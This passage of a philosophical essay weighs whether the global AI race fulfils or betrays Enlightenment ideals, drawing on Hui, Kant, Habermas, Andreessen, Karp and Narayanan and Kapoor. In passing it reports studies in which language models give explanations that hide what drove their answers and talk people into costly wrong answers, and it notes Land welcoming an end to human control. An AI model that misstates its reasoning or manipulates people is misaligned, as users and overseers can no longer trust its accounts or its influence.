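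5. The axis leads to the singularity, an intelligence explosion or superintelligence, which Hui calls an "apocalyptic end".

For Hui, the race both continues the Enlightenment and heads for an apocalypse. The first leads to the second because a movement that treats its own path as the path of all humanity ends by drawing every other history into its own. Calling AI Enlightenment progress therefore doesn't rebut Hui, who agrees that it is. Nor is showing that the race is apocalyptic in his sense enough to show that it betrays the Enlightenment.

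The second step needs defending, since a country might adopt the technology without the ideas. *For a Planetary Thinking* (Hui, 2020) retells an argument by the historian Arnold Toynbee. In the sixteenth century, East Asian countries turned Europeans away because they brought a religion along with their technology. In the nineteenth century, the Europeans offered only technology, and the same countries accepted it as a neutral tool that they could govern with their own thought. Hui thinks this was naive. Something similar can happen on a small scale when a ministry buys AI software to rank job applicants. It also gets someone else's idea of a good employee, and may hire many people before it notices.

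Kissinger and Hui disagree less than they seem to. Suppose doctors in Lagos, Lima and Lyon all prescribe a drug because the same program recommends it, and none of them knows why. Kissinger would say this ends the Enlightenment because educated people have stopped relying on their own reason, while Hui would say it continues the Enlightenment because one kind of rationality now governs medicine on three continents. They can both be right, because Kissinger is thinking of how a person reasons and Hui of how a technology spreads. Hui writes that technology has "ended or accomplished" the Enlightenment. In a 2020 interview, *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, he points out that the German word for "end" can also mean completion. He adds that learning machines have left behind the mechanical age in which the Enlightenment's thinkers lived, which is quite close to what Kissinger had said.

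### Turning without slowing down

Hui wants the race to change direction, whereas most critics who dislike where it is going want it to slow down. He explains this with school physics. Acceleration is a change in velocity divided by time, and velocity has a direction as well as a speed. Suppose a car driving north at 50 km/h turns east over five seconds while keeping the same speed. Its velocity has changed by about 71 km/h, because it has lost all its northward motion and gained as much eastward motion. Its average acceleration equals that of a car that goes from a standstill to 71 km/h in the same five seconds.

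Hui argues that technology could change course and that different societies could take different courses, which he calls technodiversity. This depends on his idea of cosmotechnics, that every technology belongs to some view of nature and of how people ought to live. There have been many such views, and he thinks people can still build on them. He doesn't want anybody to give up machine learning, and he warns that praise of local tradition easily turns into nationalism.

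Hui's usual example is Chinese medicine. He says Western medicine treats the body as a mechanism and repairs it, whereas Chinese medicine tries to restore a harmony among forces that also govern the cosmos. This contrast leaves out whether the patient recovers. The Chinese chemist Tu Youyou's search for a malaria drug is a better test. Around 1970 she found a fourth-century Chinese handbook that recommended soaking sweet wormwood in water and drinking the juice. It didn't mention boiling, so she tried extracting the active substance at a low temperature, and this led to artemisinin, which has saved millions of lives. An old tradition suggested something others hadn't tried, but laboratory tests and clinical trials, which are the same everywhere, established that it worked.

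Tu's discovery supports a modest version of technodiversity, in which different traditions suggest different things to try but all accept the same test. Hui also wants to change the test, because he hopes Chinese thought could provide a new framework for what counts as scientific progress.

### From technodiversity to sovereignty

In *For a Planetary Thinking*, Hui argues that biodiversity and what he calls noodiversity, the existence of many ways of thinking, both depend on technodiversity, since people who all use the same technology will treat animals, land and one another in the same way. He objects to multiculturalism that welcomes foreign food and festivals but takes for granted that everybody uses the same machines. In his example of where those machines lead, a food delivery app sets the pace for riders, who risk traffic accidents to avoid penalties for being late.

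This essay comes closest to addressing AI in war, surveillance and administration. Hui writes that technological competition is "a battlefield on all levels", and he names companies, military defence and state administration. He doesn't think it would help if China overtook the United States, because China would hold the same kind of power and use it in the same way.

Hui blames the nation-state for much of this. In his 2024 book *Machine and Sovereignty*, he tries to think beyond it because, he writes in the introduction (which he republished in 2025), such states have never escaped "vicious economic and military competition". The book discusses two German thinkers. Hegel compared the modern state to an organism, whose parts support one another, but he saw no such support among states, only friends and enemies. Carl Schmitt, a jurist who served the Nazis, expected large blocs to replace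 the nation-state, each under a leading power that kept outsiders away. Hui is drawn to Schmitt's resistance to a single world order but not to his politics. The Russian ideologist Alexander Dugin later took up the idea of blocs, and others have used his version to justify the invasion of Ukraine.

An American bloc and a Chinese bloc, each with its own chips and models, would therefore be two copies of the same thing, not technodiversity. Hui (2025) writes in *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* that East and West are developing "the same plan, the same technology, and the same philosophy of history for domination". He adds that the East has to accelerate even faster to surpass the West, and will be unhappier for it.

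### Is the apocalyptic end argued for?

The first three steps of Hui's argument are mostly history, and he supports them with cases, but he gives very little support for the fifth. To readers who find the claim exaggerated, he replies that its truth "easily emerges when we observe the technical apparatus surrounding us". Observation shows that phones and cameras are widespread, but not that they lead to superintelligence.

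Hui does not seem to expect superintelligence soon either. In 2023 he called the singularity a myth, and in 2026, after publishing his book *Kant Machine*, he disputed the assumption that larger datasets automatically produce more knowing machines, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026). If Hui meant the apocalyptic end as a forecast, these views are reasons to doubt it.

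The claim makes more sense if it is about ambition, meaning that people on the axis act as if history led to superintelligence, whether or not it does. Pursuing a myth can still harm people. Many died because Spaniards went looking for El Dorado, the golden king or city of South American legend, which nobody ever found. On this reading, Hui can call the singularity a myth and still fear the race towards it.

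The evidence about who holds this ambition is mixed, though. Several AI companies plainly do, but neither Beijing's published plans nor Sacks's market-share target requires superintelligence. Most of the governments on the axis appear to want growth, weapons and obedient citizens, and they wanted those before the idea of an intelligence explosion was known. Hui's fifth step is therefore true of some laboratories and a few officials, but he applies it to the whole world.

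He also uses "apocalyptic" in more than one sense. The essay mentions "global self-extinction" and a "messianic acceleration towards the abyss", but the first four steps, which lead up to these phrases, concern only societies becoming alike. Societies can become alike without dying out, so these steps give no reason to expect extinction.

### Does technology have one direction?

Hui's claim that East and West build the same technology is largely true of language models. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models both descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. When American export controls left Chinese companies short of chips, they looked for ways to train the same sort of model with fewer chips rather than for a different sort of intelligence.

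Elsewhere, technology has branched more often than Hui's single axis suggests. In response to radio jamming in Ukraine, engineers developed both self-steering drones and fibre-optic ones that keep the pilot in control, and neither kind comes from a view of the cosmos.

This supports Hui's hope that technology can develop in more than one direction, but it weakens his explanation of how new directions arise. Jamming, prices, laws and shortages have produced a good deal of diversity without help from any ancient tradition, and governments can influence all of these more easily than they can revive a cosmology.

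### A different ministry, a different army

In a 2020 interview for the magazine Noema, Nathan Gardels asked Hui what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, since its main products so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and a surveillance state. Hui replied that a better algorithm for the social credit system or a better mobile network would only add to the single technological culture that already exists. He said the real question was how Chinese thought could change the idea of progress. He gave no example of a machine, a program or an office that would be different.

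A picture accompanying his introduction to *Machine and Sovereignty* suggests an example: Project Cybersyn, which Chile ran from 1971 to 1973 under President Salvador Allende. A telex network connected the country to a single mainframe computer. Software monitored factory performance, a simulator modelled the economy, and officials could meet in an operations room to make decisions. The designers wanted a distributed system to support decisions across the economy, and their British adviser, Stafford Beer, hoped workers would take part in those decisions. Cybersyn used computers in a way that neither Washington nor Moscow did. But it ran on ordinary imported equipment, owed more to British management theory than to any Chilean cosmology, and ended when the army overthrew Allende.

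A welfare ministry could make a similar change today. Most fraud software scores claimants to find people who got too much. The ministry could use the same data to find people who got too little because they never applied, show them what it believes about them and let them correct it. Estonia has offered family benefits to new parents without waiting for an application since 2019, using fairly conventional databases. This approach fits Hui's wish that technology should extend what people can do. It would also have protected Australians from Robodebt, if only by showing them how their debts were calculated. A minister could adopt it without a new philosophy of nature, but would have to decide that an unpaid entitlement is as bad as an overpayment and find the money.

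An army is a much harder case. Its commanders could choose software that looks for reasons not to strike, or buy more sensors for early warning and fewer weapons that choose targets. But whether that choice turns out well also depends on the enemy. Fibre-optic drones still have human pilots because these drones get through jamming, not because an army thought them more humane. A general who prefers a different military technology will have trouble keeping it through a war unless it works about as well as the usual one.

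### The country that turns first

Hui grants that if China or Russia slowed their pace of innovation "they would lose their competitive edge", and quotes Putin's 2017 remark about leadership in AI. He then writes that true philosophical thinking is the only possible response, which gives a defence minister little practical guidance.

A country that changes direction, like a car that turns, can keep its speed and still drop out of the race. Suppose several cars are racing north and one turns east. It is still doing 50 km/h, but its northward speed is now zero, so for the purposes of the race it has stopped. Turning helps only if the driver no longer cares who gets furthest north, or if the others turn too.

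If the car turns only 30 degrees, it still makes about 43 km/h to the north, so it loses only about an eighth of its northward progress. The European ban on most live face recognition by the police is comparable to a turn of this size or smaller. Hui would probably find such adjustments disappointing, but they are the sort of technodiversity that a government can adopt without falling far behind rivals that carry on.

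Japan once made a much sharper turn. In the seventeenth century, after long civil wars in which guns had played a large part, its Tokugawa rulers put gunmaking under strict control, and Japanese firearms changed little for two hundred years. Historians disagree about how far the Japanese gave up the gun, but the Tokugawa could neglect it because no foreign power threatened them. That security ended in 1853, when American steam warships appeared near Tokyo. Within a few decades Japan had built the modern army and navy that beat the Russians and upset Spengler. A country can evidently leave the axis for generations, as long as no better-armed power threatens it.

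Hui writes that rethinking technology in this way is "possible only when done collectively", so his proposal faces the same problem of getting rivals to act together. He doesn't expect much from their governments. In February 2025 he wrote that many intellectuals share the illusion that the powers will negotiate and work out their differences. The United States and China have since negotiated, contrary to his expectation, but they have so far agreed on very little.

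Hui proposes replacing ordinary diplomacy with an "epistemological diplomacy", led by scholars and others who produce knowledge, because diplomats represent national interests. The Pugwash conferences are a partial precedent. Soviet and Western scientists met there from 1957 and helped lay the groundwork for the 1963 nuclear test ban. But those scientists shared the same physics and used it to advise governments. Hui's scholars would have to disagree about what knowledge is for, which could make it harder for them to persuade military leaders.

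In *Yuk Hui, 'Machine and Sovereignty'*, a review in Theory, Culture & Society, Tan argues that Hui never gets rid of the problem of sovereignty. Hui thinks that a large system can stay open to local differences through recursivity, by which he means feedback loops that let the system take in the unexpected and change. Tan answers that these loops can also close the system, because a system that learns from differences may simply absorb them. China's models for monitoring speakers of Uyghur and Tibetan are a grim example, since they respond to local languages.

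Hui also considers a scenario from the Japanese philosopher Kojin Karatani, in which states hand their military sovereignty to the United Nations as a gift, and asks whether science and technology could be given in the same way. Tan objects that the international body would immediately put the technology back to use, so only its owner would change. Somebody would also have to give something up first, which is the practical difficulty that defeated the American plan for atomic energy in 1946.

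*Lecturas. En busca de un pensamiento planetario para el siglo XXI*, a review in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, is blunter. Hui insists that he isn't waiting for a world war, a climate collapse or an alien invasion to bring about the change, and he doesn't believe that a new balance of power would bring it about either. So the reviewer asks what incalculable miracle the project is waiting for. The question is fair, and the book doesn't answer it, though the Spanish edition runs to nearly 500 pages.

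Governments may use technodiversity in ways Hui wouldn't like. A state that tests its chatbots for loyalty to socialist values can call this a local path of development, rooted in its own view of the world, and tell foreign critics to respect it. Hui can reply that the censors use the same models as everyone else and want the same power. That is true, but it means a different view of the world isn't enough to make a technology different in the way he hopes. Somebody also has to judge the technology by its effects on the people who live under it, and that is the kind of universal standard Hui set out to question.

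## Is the race progress by the Enlightenment's own standards?

The Enlightenment produced several standards for judging a technology, and they can conflict. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who wrote a history of human progress in 1793–94, expected knowledge, prosperity and freedom to grow together. They often do, but when a police force learns to recognize every face in a crowd, its knowledge grows and the people in the crowd may become less free. Whether the AI race counts as progress therefore depends partly on which of the three matters most.

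### Growth as the measure

The investor Marc Andreessen measures progress by growth. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so only technology can keep economies growing. Without growth, he says, people fight over what already exists. He considers AI a "universal problem solver", so he calls it "a form of murder" to slow it down and let people die whom it would have saved. He also thinks liberal democracies with weak technology "lose to their autocratic rivals".

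The psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) shows that average life expectancy worldwide rose from about 30 years in the mid-eighteenth century to about 70, and that science and trade contributed greatly to the increase. Pinker also doubts that AI will destroy humanity, because he thinks people who fear this confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. But he doesn't argue for a race, and he takes nuclear war seriously enough to want smaller arsenals and a promise by nuclear powers not to strike first.

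Andreessen's charge of murder depends on numbers he doesn't give. Suppose AI would save 100,000 lives a year, so that a six-month delay would lead to 50,000 deaths. If the delay also lowered by a quarter of a percentage point the chance of a war that would kill twenty million people, it would prevent 50,000 deaths on average, and the two effects would cancel out. A country can also develop medical AI without racing to automate its weapons.

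Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society. This is a good argument for consumer goods such as refrigerators but a much weaker one for surveillance, because someone whom a face-recognition program mistakes for a fugitive never chose the product.

His economics doesn't support a race either. He believes in comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. By that principle, Americans can benefit when Chinese factories improve, so the case for beating China has to rest on security.

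Andreessen also says he believes in "enlightenment values of free discourse", but he attributes his opponents' views to resentment and lists "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign". Even if his enemies are, as he says, bad ideas and not bad people, anyone who values free discourse should answer those ideas rather than attribute them to resentment.

### The engineers' duty to the state

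In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp, the head of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska make the security argument. They complain that Silicon Valley has wasted a generation of talent on photo-sharing and food delivery apps. They say that the protection of individual rights against the state took its modern shape in the West, and that the West will need AI weapons to keep its advantage over its adversaries. They argue that engineers have a duty to help defend that protection because they grew rich under it.

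Karp and Zamiska admire the American founders, many of whom were amateur scientists. James Madison dissected a weasel and took nearly forty measurements to test a French theory that American animals were smaller and weaker than European ones. His work is an odd precedent for classified software, because anyone could repeat his measurements on another weasel, while hardly anyone outside the armed forces can check how well the Maven Smart System picks targets.

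*Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat* (Karpf, 2026) calls the book little more than a recruitment brochure for a company that wants defence contracts. Palantir does profit if governments accept the book's argument, but free societies need defending, and citizens of a country that can't stop a missile may lose their rights.

But the software works just as well for a government that stops respecting those rights. The Bulwark recalls the February 2025 meeting at which Trump and Vice President J. D. Vance berated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and doubts that the United States still stands for liberty against tyranny. Palantir's ImmigrationOS helps the state find people inside the country. In a 22-point summary of the book, posted in April 2026 and quoted in DW's *Palantir* (2026), the company writes that the question is who will build AI weapons "and for what purpose".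 Karp and Zamiska answer at length who will build them, but whoever wins the next election can change the purpose, since the weapons last longer than a term of office.

So the book justifies, at most, building some AI weapons under governments that courts and voters can restrain. It gives no reason to race to superintelligence, which could free a government from those restraints.

### Reason that can only calculate

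Karp took his doctorate in social theory at the university in Frankfurt, where Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno had taught. These two philosophers wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) in California, as refugees from Nazi Germany. They wanted to explain why such an educated and technically advanced society had turned to barbarism. Their answer was that the Enlightenment itself had helped to cause it, in roughly these steps:

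1. People fear nature, and try to master that fear first with myths and then with science.
2. To control things, science treats them as measurable and interchangeable.
3. Governments and businesses apply the same method to people.
4. Reason becomes a tool for reaching goals and can no longer say which goals are good.
5. The whole system comes to look like fate, which is how myths had once presented the world.

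They illustrate this with a story from Homer. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has himself tied to the mast and blocks his rowers' ears with wax. The ship gets through because Odysseus has given up his freedom to move and the rowers have given up hearing the song, without ever learning what they missed.

The AI race fits this description quite well. An army that counts targeting decisions per hour measures how fast it fights but not whether the war is worth fighting. Officials who say that whoever wins in AI will prevail rarely explain what the victory would be for. Kissinger and his co-authors called the AI revolution "unstoppable", as if people had no control over it.

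But the theory is too broad. It would also count vaccination campaigns as domination, because they measure people and treat them as interchangeable, and few of the people they save would agree. Jürgen Habermas, once Adorno's assistant, raised a deeper objection in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). If all reason serves control, so does the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and readers have no grounds for believing it. Horkheimer and Adorno recognized this difficulty, since they also wrote that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking.

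Habermas responded by distinguishing instrumental reason, which people use to find the best means to an end, from communicative reason, which they use to convince one another with arguments that the other side is free to reject. In a 1980 lecture he called modernity an unfinished project, because instrumental reason had outgrown communicative reason. On this view, a ministry may calculate benefits by computer as long as the people affected can argue about the rules and sometimes win.

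Karp and Zamiska also cite Habermas for the idea that a government that breaks its promises can lose its legitimacy. They conclude that the public will forgive a decadent ruling class only if it delivers growth and security. But for Habermas, legitimacy also requires reasons that citizens could accept, and a government doesn't provide those by raising income per head.

His standard is hardest to apply to war, because people who live under another country's drones cannot vote in that country, and enemies will not freely debate with each other which targets to strike.

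### Kant's test and three lists

Habermas's idea of public argument owes much to Immanuel Kant's short 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* Kant defined enlightenment as leaving a self-inflicted immaturity, the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He mocked people who let a book think for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet, three roles that a chatbot can now fill.

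Kant thought an officer on duty has to obey orders and a citizen has to pay taxes, but both must be free to criticize the army or the tax afterwards in front of the reading public. He called this the public use of reason. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he added that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it rests on a principle that would defeat its own purpose once the public knew it.

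Kant's test applies to principles, which an army could publish without revealing the names on its target list and warning the enemy. It could state what evidence it requires to add a name, how much time an officer gets to check it, and how many bystanders' deaths it will accept. The rules that Israeli officers described for Lavender, if their account is true, would be much harder to defend in public than to apply in secret. Kant thought officers should be free to describe such rules publicly, and these officers did so, but anonymously.

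The police can likewise keep the names on a watch list secret while telling the public who can end up on it, how often the software is wrong and how to get off it. This information also matters to people who aren't on the list, because the camera compares every face with those on it. The European rule that a court or independent authority must approve live face recognition provides some of this openness, because someone outside the police hears the reasons.

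An unexplained refusal of housing benefit fails the test most clearly, because there is seldom a good reason to keep the grounds from the claimant. She may be willing to use her own understanding, but the office hasn't given her the reasons she would need to do so, and her immaturity is therefore not self-inflicted.

### Would an explanation be enough?

Suppose the office explains in its letter that the claimant's address raised her fraud score by 12 points. This might accurately describe what the program did, but it is a bad reason to refuse her, since she isn't responsible for her neighbours. The explanation gives the cause of the decision, but she needs a justification, meaning a reason that the law accepts.

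"You would have qualified if you had earned $200 less last month" is much better, because she can check it against her payslip and the rules. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A practical advantage of these explanations is that nobody has to understand how the program works internally.

A further problem is that language models can give fluent but false explanations. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the pattern.

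The claimant therefore also needs to be able to appeal to a person who has the time and authority to change the decision. Appeals alone aren't sufficient, because if an office wrongly refuses 500 people and only one in ten appeals, 450 lose their money even if every appeal succeeds. The office would also have to publish its error rates, so that charities and journalists could challenge the rule itself. A benefits system with all these safeguards could pass Kant's test, whether or not it used AI. A targeting system could pass only in part, since an investigation after a strike may correct the rules but can't help the people already killed.

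Human officials often fail the Enlightenment's test too, because they give false reasons or use forms to avoid explaining themselves. Patients also rely on a doctor's understanding when they take an antibiotic they can't explain. Kant's joke about letting a doctor decide one's diet goes too far if it means that everyone must check everything. It is enough that independent experts can examine the drug and argue about it in public.

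Much of the race does poorly even by this weaker standard. There is more reason to keep a system secret when a rival might copy it, and outside experts have less time to examine it when an army wants new models in the field within 30 days. Andreessen grants that machines take choices away from people, but replies that abundance gives people more freedom in return. Kant would have rejected this exchange. He ended his essay by calling a human being "more than a machine" and asking governments to treat people accordingly.

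### What Kant expected from rivalry

Kant saw some good in rivalry between states, and his reasons suggest a better Enlightenment defence of the race than Andreessen or Karp and Zamiska provide. In his *Idea for a Universal History*, also from 1784, he argued that competition rouses people from laziness, and that a state with rivals can't keep its own people ignorant and unfree without damaging its trade and weakening itself abroad. Something like this happened after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, when the US Congress put large sums into science teaching and loans for university students.

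The argument works only as long as states need educated and reasonably free people in order to compete. If AI removes that need, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the race could destroy the mechanism through which Kant hoped rivalry would do good.

Kant also saw the danger of arms races. In 1795 he wanted states to abolish standing armies in time, since each army provokes others to grow without limit until peace costs more than a short war. He hoped that repeated wars would eventually exhaust states into joining a league. That hope was more reasonable before anyone had a weapon that could destroy those states in a single war, leaving them no chance to learn from it.

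### Those who would be glad to see it end

Some writers think the Enlightenment's democratic standards are the problem. The best-known text of their movement, neoreaction, is *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) by the British philosopher Nick Land. He drew on the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and wanted the state run like a business. They argue that voters reward politicians for spending what technology produces, and that universities and the press, which Yarvin calls "the Cathedral", enforce belief in equality as a church enforces doctrine. They think being able to leave a badly run state, as a customer leaves a shop, would make people freer than being able to vote in it. Land goes further than Yarvin and welcomes an intelligence explosion that would end human control of the future.

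Peter Thiel's essay *The Straussian Moment*, written for a conference in 2004, is more cautious. Thiel argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had exposed the weakness of a West that had stopped asking what human beings are and what they would die for. He thought debates at the United Nations would not protect it, and suggested secret cooperation between intelligence services as a better route to peace under American leadership. This proposal clearly rejects Kant's test. Yet Thiel also asked how to "fortify the modern West without destroying it altogether", and Hui observes that Thiel wants to preserve the West more than to negate the Enlightenment.

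The evidence weighs against the claim that democracy holds back growth. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that countries that became democratic were about 20 per cent richer per head after 25 years than they would otherwise have been. Being able to leave a country is also poor protection in a race, because a winner with a decisive advantage might leave no other country worth fleeing to.

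*On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* (Hui, 2017) explains neoreaction through Hegel's "unhappy consciousness", a mind that feels a contradiction in itself but can't resolve it. Hui finds this contradiction in globalization, which enriched the West and then let other countries catch up. Neoreactionaries blame equality and democracy for what Hui thinks is simply the loss of a privileged position.

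This may describe their mood accurately, but it doesn't refute them, because anxious people are sometimes right. Hui's historical points are stronger objections. The Enlightenment was never united behind democracy. Denis Diderot and Thomas Paine attacked kings and churches, while David Hume and Edmund Burke defended the old order. Yarvin admires Frederick the Great of Prussia, who sheltered Voltaire and presented himself as an enlightened ruler, so he is using one part of the Enlightenment to attack another. Land rejects universal values, yet his own vision, in which every culture dissolves into one intelligent machine, is as universal as Diderot's.

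By February 2025 Vance, who has close ties to Thiel and Yarvin, was vice president. Hui responded that it was necessary "to affirm and expand reason beyond the West". He had told Kissinger that the race continues the Enlightenment. He dislikes where it leads, but he sides with reason against people who would welcome the end of the Enlightenment.

These camps overlap somewhat. Andreessen claims Enlightenment values in the same manifesto where he takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and names him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

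### A technology like electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this dispute rests on a false picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be enormous but to take decades. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and finally organizations and laws adapt.

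The last stage is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, less than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

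If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, reaching superintelligence first matters much less than using AI well, which is close to the position in China's published plans, and institutions have time to decide what they want from the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and they want societies to keep limits on AI that better design cannot remove.

This view concerns AI's effects rather than its capabilities, so more capable models don't refute it, but this also makes it hard to test. Its proponents did make two specific predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second already looks doubtful. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared a model with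 paid human volunteers at influencing people who were taking a quiz for money. The model was better at talking quiz takers into wrong answers, which cost them part of their winnings. The volunteers weren't trained persuaders, so the study alone doesn't settle the matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. By 2026 it was a good deal closer. AI was doing much of the programming at leading laboratories, though Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loop could not yet sustain itself.

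Their account of slow adoption fits large organizations fairly well. For example, the Pentagon missed its own deadline for replacing a single company's models. The account fits war less well, since a language model was helping to rank targets in Iran little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Their 2025 essay explicitly excludes military AI, which is a large gap for anyone applying it to rivalry between states. Careless uses also spread faster than careful ones. A factory has to be rebuilt before it benefits much from a new technology, but the two men at DOGE could use a chatbot to cancel hundreds of humanities grants without reorganizing anything. As a review on the legal site Jotwell points out, slow diffusion is no argument against rules for harm AI already does.

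*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. It concludes that the United States and the West must keep control of the technology's direction. So how fast a country expects offices and armies to adapt directly affects whether it thinks it must race.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements would shrink if people knew more. The table gives each side's idea of progress and a finding that challenges it.

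| Position | What progress means | A finding that would count against its view of the race or of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Growth and abundance | A slower pace would save more lives than it costs |
| Karp and Zamiska | Free societies that can defend themselves | Governments use the new tools mainly to weaken rights at home |
| Horkheimer and Adorno | Freedom from domination | Offices that automate give people more say than before |
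| Kant | People who think for themselves and argue in public | Racing countries open their systems to criticism as readily as others |
| Land | Technology that escapes democratic politics | Democracies innovate at least as fast as autocracies |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Benefits that reach people through institutions | AI improves itself and its effects outrun every institution |

No finding can settle the middle column. A benefits program might give no reasons but get 99.9 per cent of its decisions right, while the human office it would replace gets 97 per cent right, explains its decisions and corrects half of its mistakes on appeal. In a million cases, the program would leave 1,000 people with the wrong decision and the office would leave 15,000. From the same figures, Andreessen would presumably choose the program because it makes 14,000 more people better off, while a strict follower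 of Kant would choose the office because even the 1,000 are entitled to an answer.

Most people would probably want the program for parking permits and the office for prison sentences, with a long argument about everything in between.
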